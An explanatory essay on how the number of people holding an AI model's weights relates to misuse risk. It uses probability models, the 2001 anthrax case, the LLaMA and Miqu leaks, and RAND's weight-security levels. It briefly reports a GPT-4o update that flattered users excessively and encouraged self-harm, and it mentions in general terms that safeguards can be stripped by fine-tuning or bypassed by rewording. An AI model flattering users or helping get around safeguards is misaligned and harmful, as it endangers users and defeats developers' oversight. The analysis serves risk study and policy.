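# Does the misuse of an AI model depend on how many people hold its weights?

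## What it means to hold a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines, some share them with selected partners, and some publish them for anyone to download. The number of people who have a copy seems a natural measure of the risk of misuse, and in 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked the public whether weights should count as "widely available" once they reach a certain number of recipients.

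Suppose one developer gives a model to 500 organisations, one of which is a criminal group, and another releases a model that a million people download, none of whom means any harm. The second model has 2,000 times as many recipients, but only the first has reached someone who wants to misuse it. Ranking the models' risk of misuse by number of recipients alone would put them in the wrong order.

### What a holder can do

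A holder is a person or organisation with a usable copy of the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from access to it, because people who can download published weights can do little with them if they lack suitable hardware or the skill to set the model up.

A holder who has the means can run the model as often as the hardware allows, with no account and no record that the developer can see. A holder can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. For instance, developers in Singapore built Sea-Lion V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on top of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Because weights are computer files, a holder can also copy them and pass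 the copies on.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user sends requests and receives answers through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send the requests). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options on a seven-level scale, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public. The threshold that matters for misuse is in the middle of the scale, where the public can download the weights. Models past that threshold are called open-weight models.

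When people use a model without holding its weights, the developer can respond to misuse by updating safety filters, withdrawing a user's access, monitoring patterns of use, or shutting the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). None of these measures works on a copy that someone else holds.

Hosted models can still be misused. Users find wordings that get past the safeguards, and some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can also weaken its safeguards. Solaiman and colleagues add that thieves can steal API keys. But much of the protection in hosted access comes from the provider's ability to correct mistakes after release. A provider that discovers a problem can block the account and change the filter for every user at once.

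### What changes when the weights are public

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes three consequences of making weights widely available.

People who hold a model's weights can customise it in ways the developer never planned. Besides fine-tuning the model, they can compress it, cut parts out of it or merge it with another, all of which takes far less skill and computing power than training a new one. The developer's tests therefore describe only the model as released. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harm) are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced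 outsider could get out of it after altering it.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses oversight of the model and cannot take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it has no control over the copies.

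A website can still delete the files it hosts. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated person can look for a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central website to ask to remove it. Licences also do little to restore control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

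The last consequence NTIA describes is that holders can run the model on their own computers or on rented machines, so they don't have to send their data to the developer. A hospital can use the model on patient records it is not allowed to share. A holder planning a crime gets the same privacy, and the developer cannot deny it to the criminal while offering it to the hospital once both have the weights.

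Developers can also move along the scale in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the risk framework with Concordia AI, did this with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The first stage was vetted access, where the developer checks recipients before accepting them. Z.AI could no longer choose who received the model once it had published the weights.

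### Four different counts

The level of distribution is the number of people or entities that have received the weights. Hardly anyone can observe that number directly for an open-weight model, so people tend to use a different count instead. The numbers of holders, downloads, users of a hosted service, and people affected are easy to confuse.

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model, installs it on its own servers and builds a chatbot that 200,000 customers use. An automated test at the bank also downloads the model's files every night. After a year, the bank has downloaded the model about 365 times but is still only one holder. Its customers use a hosted service, and none of them has the weights. The people affected include those customers and anyone whose loan application the bank's staff assessed with the model's help, even if they never used the model themselves.

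Download counts cause the most confusion because they are the easiest figure to find. Most published counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The site counts every request for certain files, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. These are small configuration files unless the model's software library specifies otherwise, so the count can rise when nobody has downloaded the weights. A request for information about one of these files also counts, even if the file itself isn't retrieved. The standard figures include repeated requests from the same person because they "are not deduplicated by user", according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Organisations can pay for more detailed logs and use them to estimate the number of separate downloaders.

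Download totals can be too high or too low. Automated tests and bots inflate them, especially for small models, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open language models. But a company or cloud service may download a model once and then run it on a large scale from its own copy, and some people get their copies from other sites. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's records, corrects for part of this by counting at most one download per user per day. That removes the repeats when a program fetches the same file a thousand times in an afternoon, but the bank's nightly test would still be counted 365 times a year.

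These problems matter less for comparing models than for counting holders. *The ATOM Report* found that Hugging Face's downloads correlate strongly with the other evidence of use its researchers could get, so a model with a hundred times the downloads of another is probably much more popular. But the number of downloads may be far from the number of people with a copy. People's Daily, citing China's industry ministry, reported in November 2026 that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads in total, which is more than the world's population of about 8 billion.

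A total like that also counts very different models together. Tencent Tech's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) gives figures from Hugging Face's own review of the first seven months of 2026. On the site, 1.5% of the models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and most models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) made up 83% of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion made up about 1%. Özcan and colleagues note that much larger models are often more capable, though size is an imperfect guide. So most downloads are of models that probably matter least for serious misuse.

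The figures for a single large model are more useful, though still rough. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, showed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 soon after Z.AI published the weights in September 2026. The number of holders could be far lower, given how Hugging Face counts downloads. It could also grow without changing the figure, because a holder can give a colleague a copy without making a request to Hugging Face.

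Far more people use hosted services than are likely to hold the weights of any of these models. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week in early 2026. People also use open-weight models through hosted services. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one week of November 2026, according to People's Daily. The people who sent those requests did not need the weights. The company running the model did, and it could monitor their requests whether or not it was the original developer.

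The number of people affected has no fixed relation to the other three. One holder who uses a model to write fraudulent messages might reach thousands of people, while a thousand hobbyists who run the same model at home might affect only themselves.

### Two claims about risk

Two claims about the number of holders recur in the debate over open weights, and people sometimes present them as if they were rivals.

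The first claim is that risk rises with the number of people who hold the weights. Solaiman and colleagues argue that as more people gain access to a model, more can benefit from it, but the number of potential malicious actors also grows. NTIA warns that wide availability lets a wider range of people use and extend a model's abilities, "including irresponsible and malicious users". Both argue from general reasoning, and neither measures how quickly the number of malicious users grows. The reasoning is still hard to reject for an open-weight release because, as Tse and colleagues point out, such a release can't admit some people and keep others out. A developer therefore has no way to ensure that a million downloaders all mean well.

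The second claim is that a few malicious holders are enough for serious harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but say the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Tse and colleagues describe one way a small number could matter a great deal, in which a skilled team removes the safeguards once and publishes the altered model for people without that skill to download. Zhang adds that in cybersecurity an attacker needs only one successful method, while the defender has to guard against all of them.

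Both claims can be true. Call the fraction of holders who would try to cause serious harm the malicious share, or *p*. The expected number of malicious holders is the number of holders multiplied by *p*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is one in 100,000. A release to a million people then reaches ten malicious holders on average. A release to 500 reaches 0.005 on average, which means that only about one such release in 200 would include a malicious holder. The first claim holds because the wider release is far more likely to reach someone dangerous. The second can also hold because the calculation doesn't measure how much damage each malicious holder could do. If one is enough to cause the harm, a release to 500 that includes a malicious holder is as serious as a release to a million.

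In the two releases at the start, the smaller group contains one malicious holder and the larger group contains none, because *p* is one in 500 in the smaller group and zero in the larger. The number of holders is a fair guide to the number of malicious holders only when *p* is similar across the groups, and a developer who selects recipients is trying to make it lower in the selected group. Good vetting does lower *p*, but bad vetting might leave it unchanged, or even raise it if the people most eager to pass the checks are those who stand to gain from misuse.

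A model with few holders is not necessarily safe, because one of them may want to misuse it or may leak the weights to others. The number of holders still matters, because each additional unvetted holder raises the chance that at least one wants to do harm. How much harm an extra malicious holder adds depends on what that person can do with the model and on the marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to the tools people already have.

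## How the chance of a malicious holder grows with the number of holders

Suppose that every holder of a model's weights has the same small chance, *p*, of being malicious, and that one holder's intentions have no bearing on another's. One holder is then harmless with probability 1 − p. Two holders are both harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N holders are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is the remainder:

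1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N holders has probability p of being malicious, the expected number of malicious holders is Np. When Np is far below 1, this number is almost equal to the chance that at least one holder is malicious. The gap between them widens as Np grows, because some releases reach two or more malicious holders, and those after the first raise the expected number without affecting whether the release has reached at least one.

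In the table below, 50 holders might be a developer's vetted partners, and a million might be the holders of a popular open-weight model. Both values of *p* are guesses.

| Number of holders | Expected malicious holders if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected malicious holders if p is 1 in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
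| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 1 | 63% |

The chance of at least one malicious holder is about 63% whenever the expected number is exactly 1. For example, 10,000 holders might each have a one-in-10,000 chance of being malicious. About 37% of such releases would include no malicious holder, but the average would still be one because others would include two or three.

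Suppose a government will accept at most a 1% chance that a release reaches a malicious holder. If *p*, the chance that any one holder is malicious, is one in 10,000, the government can allow about 100 holders. If *p* is one in a million, it can allow about 10,000. The limit is roughly 0.01 divided by *p*, so an estimate of *p* that is wrong by a factor of 100 makes the limit wrong by the same factor.

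A trial with a small group doesn't solve this problem. If 100 partners hold the weights, the chance that none of them is malicious is 99% if *p* is one in 10,000, and still 37% if *p* is one in 100. A rule of thumb in statistics is that when there are no cases among *n* people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 100 partners that is 3%, which would mean 30,000 malicious holders in a release to a million similar people.

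### When one malicious holder is enough

If *p* is one in 10,000, going from 10,000 holders to 50,000 raises the chance of at least one malicious holder from 63% to more than 99%. Going from 50,000 to a million then adds less than one percentage point. The chance levels off because an extra malicious holder only affects it if there wasn't one already. The expected number of malicious holders keeps growing, from 1 to 5 to 100.

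The better measure of risk depends on the type of harm. If a skilled team strips out a model's safeguards and publishes the result, a second team that does the same adds little harm, so the better measure is the chance that at least one such team exists. With fraud, each new fraudster finds new victims, so the expected number of fraudsters is the better measure, and a release to a million people would be about 20 times as bad as a release to 50,000.

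Adding holders beyond the first 50,000 still raises the risk of the worst harms, because most malicious holders would probably lack the skill or materials to cause a catastrophe. If one in 10,000 holders is malicious and only one in 1,000 of those could cause a catastrophe, then one in 10 million holders is both malicious and capable. The chance of at least one such holder would rise from 0.5% with 50,000 holders to about 10% with a million. The rarer such people are, the longer the risk keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of holders.

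### Risk that builds up over time

So far *p* has been the chance that a holder is malicious at all. But people keep their copies for years, and someone who is harmless this year may not be next year. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) calculates what happens when many people can each cause a catastrophe and each has a small chance of doing so every year. The paper is about why nobody has found signs of other civilisations in the galaxy, but its mathematics applies to any technology that gives many people that power.

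Sotos's model has two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or states that control some means of ending civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them uses it. After y years the number of chances for disaster is E × y, so the probability that civilisation has survived is (1 − P)^(Ey). This is the same expression as before, with years of exposure in place of a simple count of holders. Setting it to one half and solving for y gives the median time to disaster, which for small P is about

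ln 2 ÷ (E × P), or 0.7 ÷ (E × P)

If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing the disaster, E × P is 0.001 and the median time until it happens is about 700 years. Ten thousand people with a one-in-10-million chance each give the same product and so the same median. But in both cases, the chance that the disaster has happened reaches 1% after only about ten years.

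Sotos had some data for E but almost none for P, so the values of P are illustrative. A search of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, found about 1.5 million author names on papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, of which about 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. Sotos used these figures to suggest how many people might be able to exploit a dangerous new technique, but acknowledged that far fewer were engineering organisms at the time. Anyone applying the model to AI weights would have the same difficulty, because it is easier to estimate the number of holders than to learn their intentions.

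The model also assumes that E and P never change, that everyone has the same P and acts independently, that the weapon always works, and that its first use ends civilisation. When Sotos instead lets E, the number of capable people, grow by 2% a year, the median falls from 700 years to about 135. The assumption that the weapon always works is much harder to defend for AI models, because a holder's attempt at serious harm could fail or do limited damage. Sotos partly addresses this by counting in E only people who can both make and deliver the weapon, and notes that better defences would reduce E. A million people could therefore hold a model's weights without E being a million.

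### Harm from people who mean well

A holder can also do harm by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can act without the others' agreement. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

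In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each person estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, but *p* is now the chance of an honest misjudgement. Even if the group's average estimate is quite accurate, the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether anyone acts, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

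A vetted partner might publish a model's weights out of a sincere belief that everyone should have them. In a small group, this could be a bigger danger than malice. If each of 50 trusted partners had a 0.1% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5%. That is ten times the chance that at least one is malicious, if *p*, the chance that any given partner is malicious, is one in 10,000.

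The more obviously harmful an action is, the fewer well-meaning people will misjudge it. If the true value in the model is −3 instead of −1, each person's chance of error falls from 16% to about 0.1%. But for someone who wants to cause harm, evidence that an action would be terrible may be a reason to do it.

The remedies differ too. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. They can share their reasoning with the group, or require stronger evidence when more people are able to act. In one version of the model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when their estimate of the action's value is above 1, instead of above zero. A developer could get its partners to agree to a rule like this, and the well-meaning ones might well follow it, but a malicious partner would sign the agreement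 and ignore it.

### Vetting and self-selection

The formula treats holders as a random sample from a population with a known *p*. In practice, people choose whether to seek the weights, and under vetted access the developer then chooses among the applicants.

Even an imperfect check on applicants can greatly reduce the chance of a malicious holder. Suppose one in 10,000 applicants is malicious, and the developer's checks reject 90% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones. About one in 90,000 of those who get the weights is then malicious. For a group of 50 holders, the checks reduce the chance of at least one malicious holder from 0.5% to about 0.06%.

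But if malicious people are ten times as likely to apply as everyone else, one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the same checks reduce the share among holders only to about one in 9,000. The vetting only cancels out the self-selection. People who download an open-weight model also select themselves, and nobody vets them.

Sotos describes the extreme case, in which someone acquires a dangerous skill in order to cause a disaster. That person's chance of trying is 100%, however many harmless people have the same skill. A developer that gives weights to 50 partners can't rely on the low average risk in their profession if one partner entered the profession to get the weights.

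### Holders who act together

Holders may not be independent either. Suppose 10,000 holders belong to 100 organisations of 100 people each, and each organisation is either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. If *p* is still one in 10,000, the expected number of malicious holders is still 1. But the chance that there are any is only 1%, compared with 63% for independent holders, because malicious holders now come in groups of 100.

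A group can also send one member to get the weights. The developer then counts one holder, though that person has the whole group's money and expertise to draw on. In a passage almauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, complain that AI companies concentrate on the lone terrorist with a virus and leave threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Using the formula encourages this focus, since it counts a criminal gang, an intelligence service and a lone hobbyist equally. This could mislead, because *Who Should We Fear More*, a model of biological attacks that require several difficult steps, suggests that when there are many steps, the likely attacker is one of the few powerful actors, even though weak ones are far more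 numerous.

Uncertainty about *p* correlates the holders' risks in a similar way. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. For 10,000 holders, the chance of at least one malicious holder is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second, so the overall chance is 32%. Putting the average of the two values into the formula would instead give 40%. Sotos argues that allowing P to vary around its average would always make survival less likely. That is true if different people have different known values of P, but this example shows that it is false if everyone has the same unknown P.

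### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters alone. If that is right, the attacker came from a small group whom the government had checked and trusted. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

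Genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores that Ivins had made and looked after. In the weeks around the attacks, fourteen people had access to the rooms that held it. Investigators also checked everyone who might have had access to the flask since 1997. That group included 131 people who could enter the laboratory in the same building and 246 who could enter one in another building, with some overlap. Another 42 had been in a commercial laboratory that had received some of the spores from Ivins.

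The investigators eliminated the others mainly because they lacked the opportunity or the skill. At the commercial laboratory, for instance, 37 of the 42 people had worked full shifts on both days when someone could have driven the first letters to the postbox in New Jersey, a 16-hour round trip. Ivins had spent more than 31 hours in the laboratory outside normal working hours in September 2001, compared with less than nine in the first seven months of that year. He could give no scientific reason for those hours.

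The US National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen separately in other samples. The reviewers also found no scientific basis for saying what skills the attacker needed. They did not examine the rest of the criminal evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

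In *Anthrax* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the FBI's contractors had generally validated their genetic tests, but that the FBI had no overall framework to make sure the contractors all worked to the same standard. According to the Associated Press' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014), the GAO took no position on whether Ivins was the attacker, and many of his colleagues were among those debating whether he could have done it.

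If the spores came from somewhere other than the flask, the group of possible attackers was larger than 14. Investigators had traced the strain to 18 laboratories besides Fort Detrick, 15 of them in the United States. An attacker from one of those would still have come from a limited group of people with special access. The National Research Council mentions inconsistent traces of the strain's DNA at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. This evidence might point to a source outside these laboratories, and the Council recommended reviewing it more thoroughly. So the case is probably an example of a malicious person in a small vetted group.

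The vetting of Ivins had clear failures. CBS News' *Panel* (2011) reports the findings of a court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, that studied his medical records. Ivins had left a psychiatric history off some medical forms but had given a psychiatrist's name on others, and nobody followed up. The panel concluded that the history would have barred him from a security clearance, and so from working with anthrax. CBS News also reported that the Army did not require periodic reinvestigation of laboratory workers until 2009, so someone who passed the check once could go for years without another.

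Better checks might have stopped Ivins, and the panel recommended changes to the screening of people who work with dangerous agents, according to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011). But warning signs are much easier to see once you know who the attacker was. No member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). Without one, screeners have to rely on general signs of trouble, which many harmless people also show. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious and a check wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, it will flag about 500 harmless people for every malicious one it could catch.

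A fair estimate of *p* would have to count everyone who has worked with dangerous germs, including those in laboratories not linked to any attack. This case alone gives 7% if we count one attacker among 14 people, or about 0.3% if we count one among the 377 in the two Fort Detrick buildings. Neither figure is a fair estimate, because investigators counted the people around this flask only after tracing an attack to it.

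Counting all those laboratories also makes the attack less surprising. If *p* is one in 10,000, a group of 14 has only a 0.14% chance of including a malicious person, or about one in 700. But a country with hundreds of such groups should expect to have a malicious insider in one of them sooner or later. Similarly, a developer that gives its model's weights to 50 partners has a 0.5% chance of including a malicious one. If 200 developers each give weights to 50 different partners, there are 10,000 holders in total and a 63% chance that at least one is malicious.

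### How large is p?

Nobody has measured what share of the people who hold a model's weights are malicious. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have tried to estimate how many people would attempt a terrible crime if they could.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that one person or a very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimates draw on past attacks, comparisons with other rare crimes, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. Righetti estimates that in a given year about 0.3 in a million people with a PhD in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for an attack, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 in a million for everyone else in the model.

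These shares are far smaller than the values of *p* in the table. If a million people with science degrees held a model's weights and were no more dangerous than Righetti's science graduates in general, the chance that at least one would try to make such a virus would be about 3% a year. Over ten years it would be about 26% if the rate stayed the same.

The figures are for one extreme crime, though, and *p* depends on the crime. Far more people would be willing to use a model for fraud than to start an epidemic, so *p* is much higher for fraud than for mass murder, even in the same group of holders. A single value of *p* for "misuse" would hide this difference.

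These estimates are also very uncertain. Righetti's model puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15%, without further help from AI, but the 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave a similar central estimate, with an even wider range. Their agreement is some reassurance that the figure is not an outlier, but they were all estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

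Experience in laboratories suggests that malice is rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions with scientists from more than 30 Swiss research institutes, only one of whom had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse of biological material. The participants pointed out that powerful tools had been available for years and that the anthrax letters were the only large-scale misuse to come out of research. A few dozen scientists are too small a sample to show whether *p* is one in 10,000 or one in a million, but their recollections are evidence against a very high *p* among trained researchers.

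How far this record applies to AI depends on why attacks have been so rare. If few people want to commit them, *p* is low and may stay low as the tools improve. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that the main obstacle has been the technology, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, the rarity of past attacks mostly reflects how few people could carry one out, and is weak evidence of how many would want to.

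Righetti estimates that if AI could coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack, the share who would try in a given year would double among science graduates, to 0.06 in a million, and among the general population, to 0.02 in a million, but would stay the same among biology PhDs. People who would not attempt a hopeless plan may attempt one that looks feasible. If so, a more capable model would have a higher *p* than a weaker one even if the same people held both.

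## How a limited distribution becomes a wide one

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N takes the number of holders, N, as given. A developer can decide how many people to send the weights to, but any of them can pass on perfect copies. If one of 50 recipients puts the files on a public website, anyone can download them, and Casper and colleagues point out that this is irreversible.

Suppose 1,000 holders each have a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance that none of them leaks in the first year is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a leak is about 63%. Over five years, the chance of a leak is more than 99%. With 50 equally careful holders, the five-year chance is about 22%. To keep the yearly chance down to 1% with 1,000 holders, the developer would need each holder's yearly chance to be only about one in 100,000.

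A leak also lets malicious people outside the original group get the weights. If the malicious share, *p*, is one in 10,000, the group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including someone malicious. But if the weights leak and 100,000 similar people download them, about ten of them will be malicious. Counting both the original group and a possible leak, the chance that at least one malicious person gets the weights in the first year is about 67%. Most of that comes from the leak, so a developer that vetted its 1,000 recipients only for malice would miss most of the risk.

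The 0.1% is a guess, and the true figure probably varies a lot between recipients. But two leaks show how a limited release can fail.

### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. People had to apply for the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said it would decide case by case, and that academics, industry research laboratories, and people in government and civil society could be eligible. Successful applicants received a download link.

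On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a BitTorrent link to the files. The link spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add it to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a code-sharing website, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, described first-hand what happened next. Presser's BitTorrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, Presser found the download link that Meta had sent to the original recipient, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. The link still worked and delivered the files directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second.

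Presser tweeted about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes putting a complete copy on servers run by the hosting company Cloudflare and changing a download script to fetch the files from them. The announcement of the new copy got more than 140,000 views, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model as a result.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. It also said it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023), but it asked websites to remove the copies. On Hugging Face, osanseviero told users that Meta had requested the removal of one of them (*Legal issue(s)*). On 20 March, 17 days after the link appeared on 4chan, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove the download script.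 GitHub applied the request to 403 linked repositories because other users had copied the script.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers the company had approved and how it had vetted them. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, some of which may have come after the leak. Approving 1% of them would have meant about 1,000 holders, as in the example above.

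LLaMA is a poor test of how well a developer could keep its weights from spreading if it tried hard. In their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Blumenthal and Hawley argued that Meta should have expected wide distribution because it had so few protections. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or letting them run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's systems. Either would have let researchers study the model without holding its weights, but would have limited the kinds of research they could do.

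The leak may also have changed what kind of people held the weights. Chris Meserole, who worked on AI policy at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the model was still relatively closed to the general public but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out". By contrast, *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA to make a model called Alpaca held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. If honest people respect the licence and criminals don't, the malicious share will be higher among people with a leaked copy than among those who download an open-weight model. The difference may be small, though, because plenty of hobbyists were also willing to ignore LLaMA's licence.

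### The leak from a Mistral customer

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan to a model called Miqu-1-70B. Testers found that it roughly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time. On one benchmark it beat every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that it was one of the company's models. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model because it wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning the numbers in it had been shortened to make the files smaller. It also had a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer identify a copy.

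A watermark can help a developer find out who leaked a model, and the fear of getting caught might deter some people, but finding the leaker doesn't get the files back. Presser thought Meta could probably trace the LLaMA leaker in a similar way, by matching the link in the torrent to the person it had been made for.

The Mistral case also shows why it matters whether we count organisations or people. A customer is one holder in the developer's records, but every employee who can copy the files could leak them. If five customers each have 200 such employees, and each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak within a year is 63%, the same as for 1,000 separate holders.

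Neither leak seems to have required bad intentions. Mensch blamed one on enthusiasm, and nobody has shown that the person who leaked LLaMA wanted to cause harm. Checks for criminal records or links to terrorist groups would probably have done little to stop people like this. A developer would need to ask whether recipients believe everyone should have the weights, and how well they control their own staff.

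We can't estimate from two leaks how often small distributions fail. Public leaks are easy to notice, but 20 partners keeping a model private for years attract no attention. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the leaked model "quite openly", so its customers may have had fewer restrictions than they would for its best model. The two cases do show that a model can leak within days of its release, and that limiting it to a few approved customers is not enough to prevent a leak.

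### Thieves and insiders

A developer that gives its weights to nobody can still have them stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, based on published evidence and interviews with more than 30 experts. They include exploiting software flaws, bribing employees, getting an accomplice hired and breaking in with weapons. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

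RAND divides attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and describes the level of security a developer would need against each. Each level includes the protections in the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Restricted access to sensitive files, basic staff training |
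| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy on the network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
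| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND treats the number of places that hold the weights as a basic security problem. It recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. A developer can guard its main servers well and still lose the weights if someone has left another copy on a less secure machine.

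The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless developers cut the number drastically, perhaps to "the low tens". Others said this was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks. RAND suggests that developers could avoid much of this trade-off by giving staff more restricted ways to work with the model. For example, researchers might be able to run experiments through software that prevents them from copying the weights. Hundreds of people could then use the model without being able to leak it, though developers would still need to monitor the few who manage the software.

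Keeping weights secure is harder when a developer sends them to other organisations. The developer's own security might be good enough to stop a criminal syndicate, but that would be little help if one of its 50 partners kept a copy on a server that an amateur could break into. The developer would have to check the security of all 50 partners as well as their intentions.

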